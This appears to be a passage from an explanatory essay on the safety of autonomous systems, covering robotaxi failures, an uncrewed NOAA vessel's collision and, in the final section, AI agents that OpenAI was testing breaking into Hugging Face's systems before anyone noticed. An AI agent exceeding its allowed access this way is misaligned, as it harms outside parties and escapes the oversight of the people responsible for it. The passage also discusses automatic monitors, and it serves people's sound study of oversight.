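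In crash statistics, this is one injury crash that another driver started. The statistics don't show that every Cruise taxi with the same software might have done the same thing. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not properly told regulators about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

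Some failures involve no crash. By late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times since the start of the school year when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. At least five of these came after a software update meant to fix the problem, according to the district. Nobody was hurt, so an injury rate would not include them. Waymo recalled the software in December. Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses, and the count alone is not enough to tell whether they do it more than Waymo cars. However, the repeated failures show that one update to the whole fleet may not correct a mistake.

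Crash rates also leave out harm to people who never come near the car. A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire station may delay an engine on its way to a fire a mile away. San Francisco's fire department said in August 2023 that it had logged 55 reports that year of self-driving cars interfering with its work. The problem persisted in July 2026, when NHTSA wrote a letter about driverless cars at emergency scenes.

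A police officer can wave a human driver past a fire hose or tell the driver to reverse. With an empty car, the officer needs the software to recognize the gesture, or a remote worker to answer quickly. A regulator could test this by having firefighters direct driverless cars around a staged emergency and measuring how often the cars follow the directions and how long they take. Such tests would cost little compared with driving the millions of miles needed to measure rare crashes.

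If the figures for Waymo's lower injury rate are roughly right, replacing ordinary drivers with its cars would prevent many injuries. The cars would have to block fire engines very often to outweigh that benefit. But a city deciding whether to admit driverless cars needs evidence on both injury rates and incidents such as blocked fire engines.

### An uncrewed vessel that could not keep watch

An empty vehicle may be unable to avoid other traffic. On August 10, 2024, the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had a small research vessel on Lake Erie with nobody aboard. It was in a mode that automatically returned it to a fixed position whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A 45-foot recreational boat ran into it at about 20 knots. The boat's operator suffered minor injuries, and the research vessel was a total loss.

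*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings the NTSB released on October 27, 2026. The uncrewed vessel showed only about a foot of hull above the water, had no horn to warn approaching boats, and could not assess nearby traffic or steer out of the way. A remote pilot on shore was responsible for it, but the NTSB judged his monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions.

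The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that the pilot was working from home and that the vessel's navigation cameras were off, so he could not have seen the boat on them, however attentive he was. The recreational boat's radar and its receiver for other vessels' position signals were also off, which the rules allowed for a boat of that size. The receiver would have shown the research vessel. The recreational boat's operator had six decades of boating experience, but he had little chance of spotting a foot of hull in waves about three feet high.

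NOAA had automated one task, staying in place, but had removed the crew who would also have kept a lookout. The investigators concluded that the vessel was operating without a proper lookout. Readers can miss this gap when a vessel is called "uncrewed", because the word describes who is aboard, not what the machine can do.

Schuler reports that the NTSB asked NOAA to match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, surroundings and operating mode. A vessel that can detect and avoid traffic may need only occasional checks. In a busy boating area, a vessel that can only hold its position needs someone to watch continuously for traffic, with working cameras and some way to move the vessel or warn other boats. The same vessel might need less attention in the middle of an empty lake.

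The NTSB also wanted the manufacturer to make the vessel easier to see, and the Coast Guard to set national standards for visibility, collision avoidance and safe navigation. Greater visibility would help even when the remote pilot isn't looking, because people on other boats could avoid a collision. That depends on them keeping a good lookout, so greater visibility works best alongside better monitoring.

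### AI agents that outnumber their monitors

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on computers on their own, and one person may be responsible for far more of them than anyone could watch. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13, but OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person over 190 hours, so the first check has to be automatic.

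OpenAI's immediate remedies relied on people. Its staff moved to contain the agents, and the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It makes sense to divide the work between automatic monitors and people. A monitor can search every message and stop an agent that crosses a defined limit, and stopping is usually safe for software that isn't controlling anything physical. People can then take the time to find out what happened and decide whether to restart. But a monitor can miss things too, so a company that relies on one has to test it with planted failures, just as it would test a person.
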